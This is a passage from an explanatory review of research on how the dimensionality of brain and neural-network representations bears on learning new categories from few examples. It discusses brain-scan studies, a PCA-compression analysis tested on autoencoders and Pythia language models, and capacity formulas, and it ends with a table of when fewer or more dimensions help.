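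As Elmoznino and Bonner acknowledge, this does not show that the brain's own representation has many dimensions. Suppose a brain area uses only three dimensions. A network with three dimensions predicts it well only if they are the right three, but a network with 500 is more likely to include them, and the weighted sums can give the rest zero weight. High-dimensional networks should therefore tend to predict better even if the brain's representation is low-dimensional.

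Their other experiment bears more directly on learning. They kept each layer's features fixed and used the prototype rule to learn 50 new kinds of object. Layers with a higher dimension again did better. However, they gave the rule 50 images of each kind, far more than a handful, so much of the noise that a high class dimension suppresses would already have averaged out. They measured the dimension of all images together, whereas $D$ in Sorscher and colleagues' formula is the dimension of a single class. To connect the two, Elmoznino and Bonner checked how far images lay from their class centre along the line between two classes, relative to the size of the class. This distance was smaller in layers with a higher dimension, as the theory predicts.

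The link may not hold for all networks. In a preprint, Conwell and colleagues compared trained networks of very different designs and found no relation between a network's dimension and how well it predicted the visual cortex. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that a network's design affects its measured dimension in ways unrelated to what it has learned, so comparisons should keep the design fixed. They averaged each feature over the whole image before measuring dimension, and their own result was weaker without this step.

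### Moving the class centres apart

St-Yves and colleagues used the brain scans of the same eight volunteers to measure the quantities in Sorscher and colleagues' formula across human visual cortex. Because scans are noisy, they relied mainly on a network trained to predict the brain's responses, which also let them test about a million pairs of concepts. They confirmed the formula on both the predicted and the measured responses.

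The prototype rule generally worked better in areas with a larger signal, meaning that the class centres lay further apart relative to the spread of each class. Lower dimension tends to reduce the rule's accuracy, yet dimension tended to be lower in the more accurate areas, and was lower in every area than in the raw pixels. Only the larger signal could therefore explain why the rule did better on brain responses than on pixels. The largest improvement came in the earliest visual areas. Later areas differed in both signal and dimension, but the effects of these differences on accuracy largely cancelled out.

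Unlike the brain, the early layers of trained networks gained accuracy mainly through higher dimension. But in the last layers, the signal grew while the dimension fell, as in the brain. St-Yves and colleagues suggest that the brain may favour separation over dimension because its responses vary from one viewing to the next, and a high-dimensional representation can amplify this noise.

No class in the human data had a dimension above 30, even in brain areas with far more than 30 measurement points. This is consistent with the nearly 10,000 dimensions that Gauthaman and colleagues detected, because the participation ratio gives little weight to faint components, and a single class should vary less than the whole domain. But brain scans average the activity of many neurons at each point, so they probably underestimate the dimension. This averaging could also explain why St-Yves and colleagues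 did not find the late rise in dimension that Sorscher and colleagues saw in monkeys, though so could the difference in species.

These measurements fit premise 3 well. The representation brings items of the same class together relative to the distance between classes, and a simple rule can then tell the classes apart. The measurements don't measure how many directions separate the class centres, which is the number that matters most for premise 4.

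### Do better learners have more dimensions?

In *Higher-dimensional neural representations predict better episodic memory*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared brain scans of 468 people who learned which names went with which faces. People whose brain responses had more dimensions remembered the pairs better.

*Effective learning is accompanied by high dimensional and efficient representations* (2017) found something similar in people who practised judging the value of 12 computer-generated shapes over four days. Its measure of dimension reflects how easily a linear rule can divide the shapes into two groups, much like Cover's count of possible labellings. Faster learners had higher-dimensional responses on the final day. The measurement came after most of the learning, so the extra dimensions could be a result of learning well rather than its cause.

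*Dimensionality and Topological Stability of Neural Representations in the Human Brain* used repeated scans of students taking a university course to estimate the intrinsic dimension of their brain activity. In the temporal fusiform cortex, which supports complex perception, higher dimension predicted better performance, but in the angular gyrus, which supports abstract concepts, lower dimension did. A course involves far more than a few examples, and students with different dimensions may also differ in other ways. Still, finding opposite results in the same students suggests that no single dimension is best for every kind of learning.

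### How many features to keep

Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, asked directly how long the list of features should be. Their learner works in two stages:

1. It receives $n_u$ unlabelled items, each with $p$ numbers, applies principal component analysis and keeps the first $k$ components as its features.
2. It receives $n_l$ labelled items and fits a weighted sum of the $k$ features to the labels. If many sets of weights fit equally well, it uses the minimum-norm solution.

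The labels are numbers, not classes. In the simplest version, the items have variance $\lambda$ along one strong direction and variance 1 along all the others.

Suppose that each item has 1,000 numbers, $\lambda$ is 10, and the label depends only on the strong direction, with no random errors. The learner has 100 labelled items. Njaradi and colleagues' formulas, which are exact for very large numbers of items and features, then give roughly these results:

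| Unlabelled items | Variance missed with one component | Variance missed with all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 25% |
| 100 | 12% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 25% |

A learner that uses all the features fails to predict a quarter of the variation in the labels, because 100 examples are too few to estimate 1,000 weights. Unlabelled items do not help it, since it keeps every direction. A learner that uses one component has only one weight to estimate, so its accuracy depends almost entirely on whether principal component analysis has found the strong direction. Here that takes more than $p/(\lambda-1)^2$ unlabelled items, or about 12. With fewer, the first component is essentially a random direction. Using one component becomes better than using all the features at about 50 unlabelled items.

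Strong compression therefore works best when unlabelled data are plentiful and labelled data are scarce. An infant who has heard millions of words before learning "koba" is in the same situation. Njaradi and colleagues found that, for a broad range of sample sizes, adding an unlabelled item reduces the error more than adding a labelled one.

A larger representation works better when there are too few unlabelled items to find the right direction, or so many labelled items that compression is unnecessary. With 2,000 labelled items in the example, the learner could find all 1,000 weights exactly. If the labels contain random errors, compression is useful over a wider range of labelled-set sizes, because a learner with fewer weights fits the errors less closely.

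All this assumes that the label depends on the direction with the most variance. If it depends on one of the weak directions, the learner that keeps only the strong one misses everything. A learner that keeps all the features does little better with 100 labelled items, missing 90 per cent, but it can improve with more examples. O'Toole and colleagues' photographs of faces had this problem.

Njaradi and colleagues tested their predictions on autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. In linear autoencoders, the best width for that layer closely matched the predictions. Nonlinear ones showed the same pattern, except when there were few unlabelled items. When the variance declined gradually across many directions, rather than being much larger in one, an intermediate width was sometimes best.

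They also tested Pythia, a family of language models saved at different points in training. A linear rule used the model's features to classify sentences as expressing a positive or negative opinion. With 2,000 labelled sentences, models that had trained for longer benefited from stronger compression, which keeps fewer components of the features. With many more labelled sentences, keeping more components was always better. Tests on nine language tasks and two model sizes gave broadly similar results. When some of the labels were deliberately corrupted, keeping fewer components worked better.

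With only about 100 labelled sentences, however, the best list was long again. Njaradi and colleagues attribute this to weak alignment between the task and the directions in which the model's features vary most. The result makes the case for compression harder to apply to human learning, because 100 sentences were the smallest sample they tested and people often learn from fewer than ten examples.

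### When fewer dimensions help and when more do

Low dimension has another benefit, which concerns the number of familiar classes that one representation can support. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, give a formula for how many classes a linear rule can divide into two arbitrary groups, per neuron:

$$\alpha\approx\frac1D\left(1+\frac1{R^2}\right)$$

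Here $R$ is the size of each class relative to the distance between centres, and $D$ is the dimension of each class, measured slightly differently from before. If $R$ is 1, a population of 1,000 neurons can support about 200 classes of dimension 10, but only about 40 of dimension 50. A linear rule has to place every member of a class on the correct side of a boundary, and a class that extends in more directions leaves less room for that boundary. So a higher dimension that makes a new class easier to learn from one example can also make it harder to keep many classes separable.

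Compressing the whole representation can also make later learning harder. *The Effect of Representational Compression on Flexibility Across Learning* varied how long people and networks practised a task before a feature they had been ignoring became relevant. Longer practice made both less flexible. The networks' features had become more compressed, so switching required more reorganisation. Training the networks to reconstruct their input as well as do the task kept the dimension higher and reduced the loss of flexibility. In Baxter's terms, the practice tasks had not been diverse enough to show which features the environment would later require.

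The effect of dimension therefore depends on what it counts and on what the learner has to do:

| What is counted | Fewer dimensions help when | More dimensions help when |
|---|---|---|
| Features the learner keeps | Labels are scarce, unlabelled data are plentiful, and the answer depends on the strongest directions | Unlabelled data are scarce, labels are plentiful, or the answer depends on weak directions |
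| Directions in which one class varies, with total variance fixed | Many familiar classes must stay separable | A new class must be learned from few examples |
| Directions in which one class varies, with the variance in each fixed | The extra directions are irrelevant to the answer | No benefit for the prototype rule |
| Directions in which the whole domain varies | The tasks are known and depend on few features | Future tasks may depend on features that earlier ones ignored |
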